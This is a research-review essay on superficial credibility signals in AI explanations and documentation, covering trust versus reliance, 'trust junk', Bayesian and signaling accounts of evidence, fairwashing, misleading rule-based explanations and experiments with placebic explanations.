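# Superficial credibility signals in AI explanations and documentation

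## Trust, understanding and the cues people judge by

A superficial credibility signal is a feature of an AI explanation or document that raises trust in a system without improving the reader's understanding of it. Such signals matter because few people can look inside an AI system, so they judge it by its answers, the reasons that come with them and the documents its developers publish. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction have all studied the problem, each field using its own terms. Wall and colleagues (2024), for instance, gave the name "trust junk" to content that raises trust but has no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

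Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how much notice her landlord must give before ending the lease. The system answers 30 days, but the correct figure is 90. One version of the screen shows only the number, while another adds three references to law journals, a university crest and a chart of average rents. The articles are real but deal with other questions, the crest belongs to the university where one of the developers studied, and the chart is accurate. None of these additions would help her find the mistake. If they make her more willing to act on the answer, they have increased her trust without adding to her knowledge of whether it is correct.

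### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on trust in machines starts from a definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what you do with the machine. People are more likely to rely on a machine they trust, but reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and whether there is time to switch the machine on. People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

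Over-reliance on AI means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A user's accuracy can hide these mistakes. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a user follows it every time, she scores 90% but has accepted all ten errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. From 729 search results, they kept only 22 studies that objectively measured whether people could tell good advice from bad, and they excluded several that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switched decisions.

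When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes as how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the system's. Someone who guesses that a flat costs 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. The measure captures reliance well enough, but it does not distinguish reliance on a good estimate from reliance on a terrible one.

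People's stated trust can differ widely from their behaviour. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Elsewhere in the paper, ratings mostly did track behaviour. Student interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) give a more everyday example. One student complained that AI is "terrible at math", while another interview remark was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

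In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed it more, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425), so differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the differences in following. People with higher trust also used the underlying evidence less (r = −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't show which came first, but they suggest how a decorative reference list might do harm, since readers who trust the AI more may check the evidence less. The findings also mean that an experiment in which a logo raises trust scores leaves open whether anyone would act differently.

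*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a causal account of when trust is deserved. A model is trustworthy if it can keep to some "contract", meaning a particular thing the user counts on, such as correct answers or equal treatment of people of different races. A user's trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together because both cost money, but a user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if someone broke the model.

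Researchers can therefore test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. In the tenant's case, they would keep the crest and the chart in place and vary how often the system gets housing law right. A user can also hold unwarranted trust in an excellent model, but then she avoids harm only by luck.

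Jacovi and Miller add that trust requires risk, a condition many experiments would struggle to meet. Asking people whether they trust a model on a task where nothing bad happens if it fails measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Online studies that pay participants a flat fee are open to this criticism.

### Explanations, model cards and system cards

An AI explanation is meant to make a system's output or workings understandable. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) sorts the forms suitable for non-specialists into four groups. For a refused loan, an explanation might list the features that counted ("two missed payments raised your risk"), show similar applicants, state a rule, or give supplementary information such as the model's accuracy. Language models can also write reasons in ordinary prose.

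A model card is a document in which developers describe what a trained model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. A system card does the same for a deployed system, which includes whatever the developers have built around the model. Both kinds of card have to cover all outputs, while an explanation usually concerns just one.

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. It is faithful if it describes what produced the output and plausible if it sounds right to the reader, a distinction that *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) takes from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg. Suppose a lending model rejected an applicant mainly because of her postcode. "Your income is low for a loan of this size" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while "Your postcode raised your risk score" would be faithful but might seem absurd to her. She can judge only whether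 an explanation is plausible, which is a problem for any study that evaluates explanations by asking people how good they are.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do, explain why, and tell when it will fail. Experimenters can test the first by showing people a new case and asking them to predict the system's output, an ability researchers call simulatability. They can test the second by asking which features drove a decision and what change would reverse it, and the third by planting errors and seeing who notices. *The Illusion of Competence* took this last approach with systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers manipulated the input on some trials, and participants had difficulty using the written explanations to work out what the system could and couldn't do.

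People tend to misjudge how well they understand things, so asking them is an easy but unreliable way to measure understanding. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes in detail. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote a full causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. One possible reason, discussed in *Subjective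 Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how it works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied the procedure to AI explanations. They asked 107 crowd workers to act as private lenders reviewing a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI estimate of the risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. Participants first studied the predictions alone, then a version with red and blue shading that showed how strongly each fact raised or lowered the estimated risk. Average self-rated understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7.

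Participants then answered eight test questions. In six, they placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three loans. They averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with just under 1.9 expected from guessing (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). Taking the test did not shake their confidence (their average rating afterwards was 4.63), but once they saw their scores the rating dropped to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. In a separate group of 40, who worked with a moderator present, just having to write down how the model behaved lowered the average from 4.60 to 3.95.

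Everybody saw the shading before taking the test, so we can't tell whether it improved their predictions, though it could have helped a little. The results do show that people rate themselves much higher straight after an explanation, when most surveys would collect the rating, than they do once they know how they did on the test.

### How a cue becomes a judgement

Proper checking takes time and background knowledge, and Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that it can be rational to give up on it. They model an explanation as a search. The explainer has *N* concepts, the listener already shares *K* of them, and the explanation succeeds once the explainer finds a shared concept to build from. Trying concepts one at a time takes *N*/(*K* + 1) attempts on average, so an explainer with 100 concepts needs 50 attempts if the listener shares one of them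 and 10 if the listener shares nine. Each attempt takes effort, so a novice may sensibly stop early and rely on trust. The model is very idealised, since every concept connects directly to every other, but relying on trust clearly need not be laziness.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, use the term "trustworthiness cue" for any information in a system that can contribute to a judgement of trust. They draw on persuasion theories from Petty and Cacioppo and from Chaiken, in which people form an attitude either by a systematic route, weighing the content itself, or by a heuristic route, noticing a cue and applying a rule of thumb. People who lack the motivation or ability to weigh the content, including most people reading a technical document outside their field, are likely to take the heuristic route.

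The tenant's second screen contains cues for several of the rules of thumb that Liao and Sundar collect. A crest suggests that experts stand behind the answer. A chart appeals to people who associate numbers with intelligent algorithms. Many links suggest thoroughness, and citations can raise trust even when they support the answer only weakly, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes. Explanations trigger another rule, that a system able to give explanations is capable, whatever those explanations contain. Appearance matters too. In a survey of 2,500 people about websites, the cue they mentioned most often was the look of the design.

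These rules can be sensible. A certificate from a regulator that really audited the system is good evidence, and a patient can reasonably rely on it without reading the audit. Liao and Sundar therefore put conditions on the cue. Its makers must use it truthfully, it must reflect something relevant about the model, and it must lead its actual readers to well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the quality of the model. Whether it does so depends on the reader. In their example of an invented app that suggests diagnoses, a list of the symptoms that mattered most is a good cue for a doctor, who can reason about it, but risks producing over-trust in a patient, who can't.

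They also recommend "expensive" cues, which take developers real effort to produce, on the theory that a dishonest developer will find them harder to provide. They count comprehensive documentation as expensive, but this looks weaker now than it did in 2022 because a language model can produce a long, formal document in minutes. For the diagnosis app, they treat certification by the company's own internal review board as a well-founded reason for a patient to trust the app, which seems generous because a company can set up a board that approves everything.

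One of their objections complicates the experiments, though. When transparency raises trust in a model that people shouldn't rely on, readers may have come to think better of the developers' intentions, although the usual interpretation is that they were fooled. A model card that lists embarrassing failures could reasonably have that effect, and a questionnaire with a single item for "trust" would not distinguish it from trust in the model.

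## What makes a credibility signal superficial

Designers can raise trust in an AI system in many ways, and the same feature can inform one reader and mislead another. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024) examined 65 papers to map these features. They found 55 through a keyword search of abstracts published between 2019 and 2022, and the other ten through those papers' citations. Forty of the papers had findings of their own that linked some aspect of a visualisation to trust, and the researchers drew nine claims from them about what makes people trust AI. They compare each design choice to a knob that a designer can set sensibly, turn up too far or misuse on purpose. They sort the nine claims into three groups.

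| Group of design choices | What can raise trust | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model design and explanation | High accuracy; explaining the model; showing uncertainty; showing where the data, model or result came from | Users who have heard that a model is accurate overlook its errors |
| Visual representation | Charts that show the full spread of the data; several views of the same data; an attractive, easy design | Users can't find the relevant chart among all the others |
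| Social engineering | Controls that users can adjust; social factors, such as a human-like agent or a colleague's recommendation | Users feel in control when they aren't |

The claims don't always hold. In one study, people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts thought it performed better, but in another, people who gave a model feedback came to trust it less, perhaps because they noticed more of its errors. The team kept only papers that reported an effect on trust, so the list can't be used to estimate how often a feature makes no difference.

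Wall and colleagues define trust junk in terms of visualisations, but their examples go well beyond charts. A developer might cite papers on deep learning techniques similar to her own, which may not give users any information they need about her model. Logos of respected organisations can bias users even if nobody intended them to. Some controls give people a feeling of influence but do nothing, like the dummy buttons at some pedestrian crossings. Human-like features, such as a voice or a character, usually count as trust junk too, because they rarely have anything to do with the underlying model.

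The term "trust junk" is a play on "chart junk", Edward Tufte's name for decoration on a graph that carries no data. Chart junk can have benefits, such as making a graph easier to remember, and Wall and colleagues allow that trust junk might also help people work with machines. It seems most justified when people avoid a good system for bad reasons. But a friendly voice would presumably raise trust in a bad system just as much, so the benefit depends on someone else having checked the system first.

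The paper also lists six "pitfalls", most of which read as advice to designers:

1. Imagine how someone could misread or misuse the design.
2. Show less, because turning up any feature too far tends to overwhelm people.
3. Weigh goals that may compete, such as trust and good decisions.
4. Don't discard a familiar convention just because experts dislike it. People like rainbow colour scales, for example, although they are hard to read accurately.
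5. Never exploit information overload or the appearance of authority.
6. Don't assume that people need a lot of information about uncertainty before they will trust a chart, although it can help to show all the relationships in the data and nothing else.

An experiment by Padilla and colleagues on charts of COVID-19 forecasts provides some evidence for the third. Participants most trusted charts with a single forecast or a shaded 95% confidence band, but these charts were the least likely to help them correctly predict the trend in deaths. When the researchers relabelled the band as 25%, 50% or 99%, trust didn't change in proportion. Charts with six to nine separate forecasts did fairly well on both trust and prediction.

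### Understanding a system and having evidence about it

Wall and colleagues treat two tests as one: whether the content has a meaningful connection to the model, and whether seeing it helps users understand the model better. The tenant's university crest fails both. But suppose a designer plots the forecasts of 30 versions of a model on one chart, so that nobody can tell the lines apart. The chart passes the first test because every line comes from a model, but Wall and colleagues still consider such a chart potential trust junk because viewers can't learn anything from it.

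Safety certificates are harder to classify. A patient can reasonably rely on one from an auditor that refuses to certify bad systems, even though she learns nothing from it about how the system works or when it will fail. So it helps to ask separately whether a signal improves understanding and whether it is evidence that the system is good. The table below gives an example of each combination.

| | Evidence that the system is good | Little or no evidence that the system is good |
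|---|---|---|
| Improves understanding | Independent test results by topic: the system was right on 98% of questions about notice periods and 80% of those about deposits | An accurate diagram of how the system looks up legal texts before answering, when good and bad rivals all work the same way |
| Doesn't improve understanding | A seal from an auditor that refuses to certify bad systems | The crest of a university where one of the developers studied |

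The diagram is easy to overlook as a superficial credibility signal because it is educational. Studying it will help a tenant understand the system better, but it should not change how much she trusts the system.

The seal is a superficial credibility signal because it raises trust without improving understanding. It isn't trust junk, though, because the audit connects it to the model. Readers learn little about the system from a superficial signal, but the signal can still have some value as evidence. The crest is superficial and nearly worthless as evidence, and most of the worry about these signals concerns cases like it.

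Jacovi and Miller draw a related distinction between two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a system reasons and finding that it matches your idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's record or from someone else's evaluation of it. They give the example of a patient who may trust a doctor because she graduated from an institute known for rigorous testing. On this account, extrinsic trust is really trust in the evaluation, so the patient has to judge whether the institute is trustworthy instead of judging the doctor directly.

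They also mention a doctor who cites studies. These can be good evidence even if the patient doesn't understand them, as long as they are respectable and support the doctor's claim. The tenant's references are not good evidence because they deal with other questions, but she would have to open them to find that out.

### How much a signal should change your mind

A signal's diagnostic value depends on how much more often it accompanies good systems than bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all legal AI systems are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 85% of the unsound ones come with references. Out of 200 systems, 90 sound and 85 unsound ones have references. If the tenant's system has them, the probability that it is sound is 90/175, or about 51%, barely higher than the 50% she started with.

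Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(sound | references) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50) ≈ 0.51

A signal's value as evidence depends on how often sound systems show it relative to unsound ones. Here that ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. To update on the signal, you multiply the odds that the system is sound by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the signal looks.

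Suppose that 60% of sound systems and 5% of unsound ones carry an auditor's seal. The seal is then 12 times as common among sound systems, and seeing one raises the probability that a system is sound from 50% to about 92%. Sound systems carry seals much less often than they provide references, but the seal's rarity among unsound systems matters more. If only one system in ten were sound, the same seal would raise the probability from 10% to about 57%, which is a large increase but still leaves enough doubt to justify further checking.

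The tenant would learn more from missing references than from references that are present. In the example, 10 sound and 15 unsound systems lack references, so the probability that a system is sound falls from 50% to 40% when they are missing. A reader can therefore reasonably be suspicious of a document that lacks a common feature and still give almost no credit to one that has it.

Weak signals can add up, but slowly. If the crest and the chart each had the same ratio as the references, and all three were independent, together they would raise the probability to only 54%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a company that pays for one kind of polish will probably pay for the others. All three therefore partly reflect the company's marketing budget, and a reader who treats them as separate evidence will give them too much weight.

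Judging a signal by its diagnostic value doesn't always give the same result as Jacovi and Miller's causal account of warranted trust. The polished interface in their example may have some diagnostic value, so a user choosing between two unknown systems could reasonably lean towards the polished one, even though Jacovi and Miller would call that trust unwarranted. The user's reasoning holds only while polish remains expensive to produce.

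### Why cost matters

Good and bad systems both carry references because references are easy to add. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) used hiring to explain what makes a signal informative. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they go by things they can see, such as education. His critical assumption is that the signal is harder for less capable people to acquire. If it isn't, everyone has the same reason to acquire it, and employers can't use it to tell applicants apart.

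In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else, a weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so she doesn't get the education. A stronger worker does, because she spends only 0.75 for the same gain. The employer can then identify the stronger workers by their education, even though in this example it makes nobody more productive.

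If a unit of education cost everyone 0.5, both groups would acquire the education, and if it cost everyone 1, neither would. The employer would learn nothing in either case. A high cost is therefore not enough to make a signal informative, which qualifies Liao and Sundar's advice to prefer cues that are expensive for developers. A glossy launch video may be expensive, but it costs the maker of a bad system no more than the maker of a good one. Passing a strict outside test costs the maker of a bad system more, because they have to fix the system as well as pay the fee.

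Spence's employers also eventually find out how good their hires are, while readers of AI documents often get no such feedback. If educated workers disappoint, employers revise their beliefs and stop paying extra for education. But a tenant who acts on bad legal advice may never learn that it was bad, let alone connect the mistake to the references that reassured her. Readers' mistaken beliefs about what a signal means could therefore last much longer.

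Job applications show how a signal can stop being informative once it becomes easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. Before language models became widespread, a proposal tailored to the job was a sign of effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers they hired.

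In a simulation of the earlier freelance market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. AI developers aren't freelancers, but the same thing could easily happen to careful-looking documentation.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models a market with two kinds of evidence: a written product that AI can help with, such as a cover letter, and "hard" evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. AI assistance saves weaker applicants more effort, so a slightly better letter no longer proves much, and stronger applicants may have to produce a far better one to stand out. Hard evidence still separates the two groups, as long as applicants can supply enough of it. But in some versions of the model, a higher minimum capacity for hard evidence leaves employers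 knowing less, because the company selling the AI tool changes its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead.

### False statements, unfaithful explanations and fairwashing

A superficial signal can be true. The crest, chart and references shown to the tenant contain no false statements. If the company had invented the three articles, it would have lied to her, and checking the references would expose the lie. The line between a superficial signal and a lie isn't always clear, since a logo can suggest an endorsement that nobody has stated.

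Unlike a crest, which teaches people nothing about a model, an unfaithful explanation gives them a false belief about it. For example, a loan applicant may be told that her low income decided the outcome when her postcode did. Fairwashing often works through unfaithful explanations. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the practice as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair when they might not be, and presents LaundryML, a tool built to show how a company could do this.

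They imagine a group of people suing a company over a model's decisions and demanding an explanation. The company runs its model on everyone in the group and records the decisions. LaundryML then searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce most of those decisions but look fairer. It gives each list a penalty, where lower is better:

penalty = (1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

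Unfairness here is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they get the favourable prediction. The company can raise β to make the rules look fairer, but they then match the model less closely. LaundryML produces 50 rule lists for each setting, and the company picks the one that suits it.

The researchers tried this on two datasets. The first held 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which the model used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model's unfairness among the people suing was 0.13. The best list of rules agreed with the model on 91% of them and had an unfairness of 0.058. The second dataset covered criminal reoffending in Florida. The best list there had an unfairness of 0.08, compared with the model's 0.17, but agreed with the model on only 75% of people. An auditor who could compare the rules with the actual decisions should notice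 a mismatch that large.

Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income group, LaundryML found rules that gave the same result and showed no unfairness among similar people. A woman who sees only her own explanation could hardly detect the trick. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that fairwashed explanations can also cover decisions about people outside the original group, which makes detection even harder.

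A company may not need special software to manipulate an explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged to that group, or that she would have got it with double the income. Both statements might be true, and the bank would naturally prefer the second. Irrelevant detail may also create unjustified trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani raised trust in a discriminatory model using only accurate information (*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, 2026).

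### An experiment with misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether a misleading explanation could persuade people with relevant knowledge. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender ranked highest among the facts to ignore, while previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court ranked highest among the facts to use.

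The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students cared about most. They also wrote three rule-based explanations of the model, each matching 97% to 99% of its predictions. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

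| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the two preferred facts, but without race or gender | 88% |

With only about ten students per group, one student's answer changes a percentage by roughly ten points. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between about 10% and the two high figures is too large to dismiss as chance. The question was also hypothetical, so the students had nothing at stake.

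An explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about which facts the model uses, because facts about people are correlated. If postcode and income largely reveal race, rules based on them will give almost the same answers as a model that uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect when two facts always have the same value, the model uses the forbidden one, and the explanation mentions only the acceptable one.

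These students read the rules, looked for race and gender, and drew a sensible conclusion from what they found, as their written reasons confirm, so they weren't responding to a superficial signal. Closer attention would have kept the tenant from being misled by the crest and references, but it wouldn't have helped the students, because the fault lay in how the rules related to the model, which they couldn't see. Being able to ask questions might help. Of six other students who explored the model with an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it, though six people are too few to settle the matter.

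### Does intent matter?

Dark patterns raise the question of intent most directly. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, and *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a catch-all for interface designs that influence users against their interests. An example is a shop that hides the "cancel" button behind five screens. Dark patterns generally steer people towards an action, such as buying or staying subscribed, while credibility signals change what people believe about a system. The two can overlap, as when a meaningless security seal at a checkout persuades someone to pay.

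Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, makes intent to deceive or manipulate central to the definition, partly to exclude designs that are merely bad. *Dark Haptics* (2025), on manipulative uses of vibration in phones, quotes a definition that applies "regardless of the designer's intent" and reports that no consistent definition exists. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) reserves "dark pattern" for deliberate deception and introduces "explainability pitfall" for unintended harm from AI explanations. In its case study, people put unwarranted trust in numerical explanations.

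Wall and colleagues cover both deliberate and accidental cases. They imagine an AI adviser that recommends insurance policies and shows so much detail that users give up and rely on a simple five-star rating. A dishonest designer might give five stars to the policy they want to sell, but a careless one could mislead people just as badly by adding the rating because it looks clear, without noticing that users now ignore everything else. Weather forecasters, presumably without meaning to mislead anyone, used a cone to show the possible path of a hurricane for decades before research found that non-experts often misread it.

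It makes more sense to leave intent out of the definition of a superficial credibility signal. The tenant is equally badly informed whether the company added the crest to impress her or it came with the website template. Experimenters can measure her trust and understanding, but they can't determine a designer's motives from what is on the screen. Spence's theory doesn't require intent either, since a student can get an education without thinking of it as a signal, and employers will still treat it as one.

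Intent does affect how a designer responds once someone points out the problem. A careless designer may remove the crest, while a dishonest one will look for another signal that works as well and will study any published test of credibility to learn how to pass it.

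## Explanations that carry no information

People may go along with a request because it comes with a reason, even an empty one. The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this in 1978 on 120 people who were about to use a library's copying machine. A researcher asked to go first to copy either five or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which added no information because that is what people use a copying machine for.

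When the request was for five pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the empty reason and 94% if given the real one. When it was for 20 pages, the empty reason lost its effect, as Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) note in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. An informative reason still made people agree more often. Langer's team concluded that people grant small favours without much thought, following a rule such as "comply if there is a reason", and start to consider the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

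The team called the empty reason "placebic", after the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. A placebic explanation of an AI system looks like an explanation but contains no information about the system. If people trust the system more after reading one, they must be responding to something other than information about how it works.

### Empty reasons in a nutrition app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in software. The researchers built a mock-up of a phone app that recommends weight-loss meals, and 30 people with IT backgrounds tried it in their lab. Participants had to plan meals for their mother, described as a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months and liked salad least of all. They entered her details, then chose her breakfast, lunch and dinner,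 each from one recommended meal and two alternatives. The researchers made the recommended lunch a salad.

Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. In paraphrase, the explanations went like this:

| What the app was doing | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for age, weight and height | The algorithm takes them into account | The algorithm uses them to work out figures such as minimum calorie intake, then builds the plan from those |
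| Asking for the dietary goal | The algorithm can then adjust the plan | The algorithm can then take the goal into account in the plan and its nutritional values |
| Recommending a meal | It will give the best result because the algorithm calculated it | It will give the best result because the calories and nutritional values are based on personal details |

The real explanations also included the system's confidence in each recommendation. Afterwards, participants rated statements about the app from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

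| Result | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating of "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| People who agreed with that statement | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| People who felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the other four statements about trust, the empty and real explanations both had a median of 4. The third row is perhaps the most worrying, because most people who read the empty explanations felt they understood the algorithm.

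With only ten people per group, the salad result could be luck. Of the 20 people who saw either no explanation or an empty one, four chose the salad, all in the same group. Random assignment would produce that about 9% of the time even if the explanations made no difference. The trust result is less likely to be luck. A split as uneven as 2 against 9 would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of such experiments, although this was one of several statements and the team ran no significance tests. The study also can't show that empty and real explanations work equally well, because when four out of ten people choose a salad, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

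The empty explanation for the salad contained no information about the algorithm, but it included a promise of "the best result". The four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three who turned it down mentioned the same promise. Some of the effect may therefore come from a confident claim, which a person could reasonably take seriously, rather than from the presence of a reason alone.

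### Empty explanations as a baseline

Most experiments on AI explanations compare a system with explanations to the same system without them. If trust rises, the cause could be the explanation's content or simply its presence. Eiband and colleagues therefore suggest adding a third group that sees an empty explanation. Comparing this group with the one that sees no explanation measures the effect of the form, and comparing it with the one that sees a real explanation measures the effect of the content. In Chromik and colleagues' study, lenders rated their understanding higher after seeing the red and blue shading. A group given meaningless shading would have shown how much of that rise depended on what the colours meant.

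The comparison is valid only if the two explanations are alike in everything except their information. In the nutrition app, the real explanations were generally longer and stated how certain the system was, so either difference could explain any advantage they had.

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, compared three groups of students using Wiski, a maths website in Belgium. The 37 students, aged 13 to 18, each solved five exercises, and the site recommended new ones after each exercise. Twelve students saw a real explanation, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another 12 read that the site recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 saw only the recommendation.

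The empty explanation made no significant difference to any of the trust ratings. The real explanation did better than the empty one on a combined score that covered competence, honesty, transparency and similar qualities, but not on a one-question measure of trust. This suggests that the students were responding to the content, at least on the combined score. Several recognized that the empty explanation told them nothing, although one wrote that "the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Two students in the group without explanations believed they had seen one.

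Their behaviour was less clear-cut. Students who saw the empty explanation accepted more recommendations than those who saw none (p = 0.039), but the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Eiband and colleagues had suggested using empty explanations as placeholders until a system has collected enough data for real ones. Ooge and colleagues recommend them for research but advise against using them in real products. The students in Belgium gave the site its lowest median score for integrity when the explanation was empty, though again the groups were very small.

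Random highlighting can serve as a baseline for explanations that highlight parts of a text or picture. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each version of the task had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each. The model was right 87% of the time, while workers without help were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Some workers saw the model's prediction and the ten words that most influenced it, highlighted in darker or lighter blue. Others saw the prediction with ten random words highlighted.

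With random highlights, people followed 73.4% of the model's verdicts, significantly more than when they saw the verdict alone. With real highlights they followed 78.7%, so they were getting something from the content of those highlights. Following the model was usually a good idea here because it was far better at the task than they were, but random highlights could be added just as easily to a model that was usually wrong.

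### When bad explanations lower trust or change nothing

Random highlights had a different effect in Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert's experiment. The 286 people whose answers they analysed first sorted 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive by themselves, then did so again with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The classifier highlighted the four words that most influenced its decision, four random words or none. They measured stated trust with a 19-item questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5.

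| Accuracy of the classifier | No highlights | Real highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Neither kind of explanation ever raised stated trust, and random explanations significantly lowered it for the medium-accuracy classifier. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, so participants were mostly judging the classifier by its results.

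The team also counted how often people changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one. With the most accurate classifier, people did this in 36% of possible cases when they saw real highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. People who saw real highlights reported less trust in the classifier than people who saw none, but were more likely to adopt its mistakes. The most accurate classifier was right 97% of the time, so these percentages are based on few decisions. The pattern did not appear with the other two classifiers.

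Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a clearer penalty. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier that was right either 70% or 95% of the time. Some students also saw red boxes that supposedly marked the parts of the image the classifier had used. In one version the boxes covered features such as eyes, ears and paws, and in another they covered the background or a vague patch of fur. The students then guessed whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

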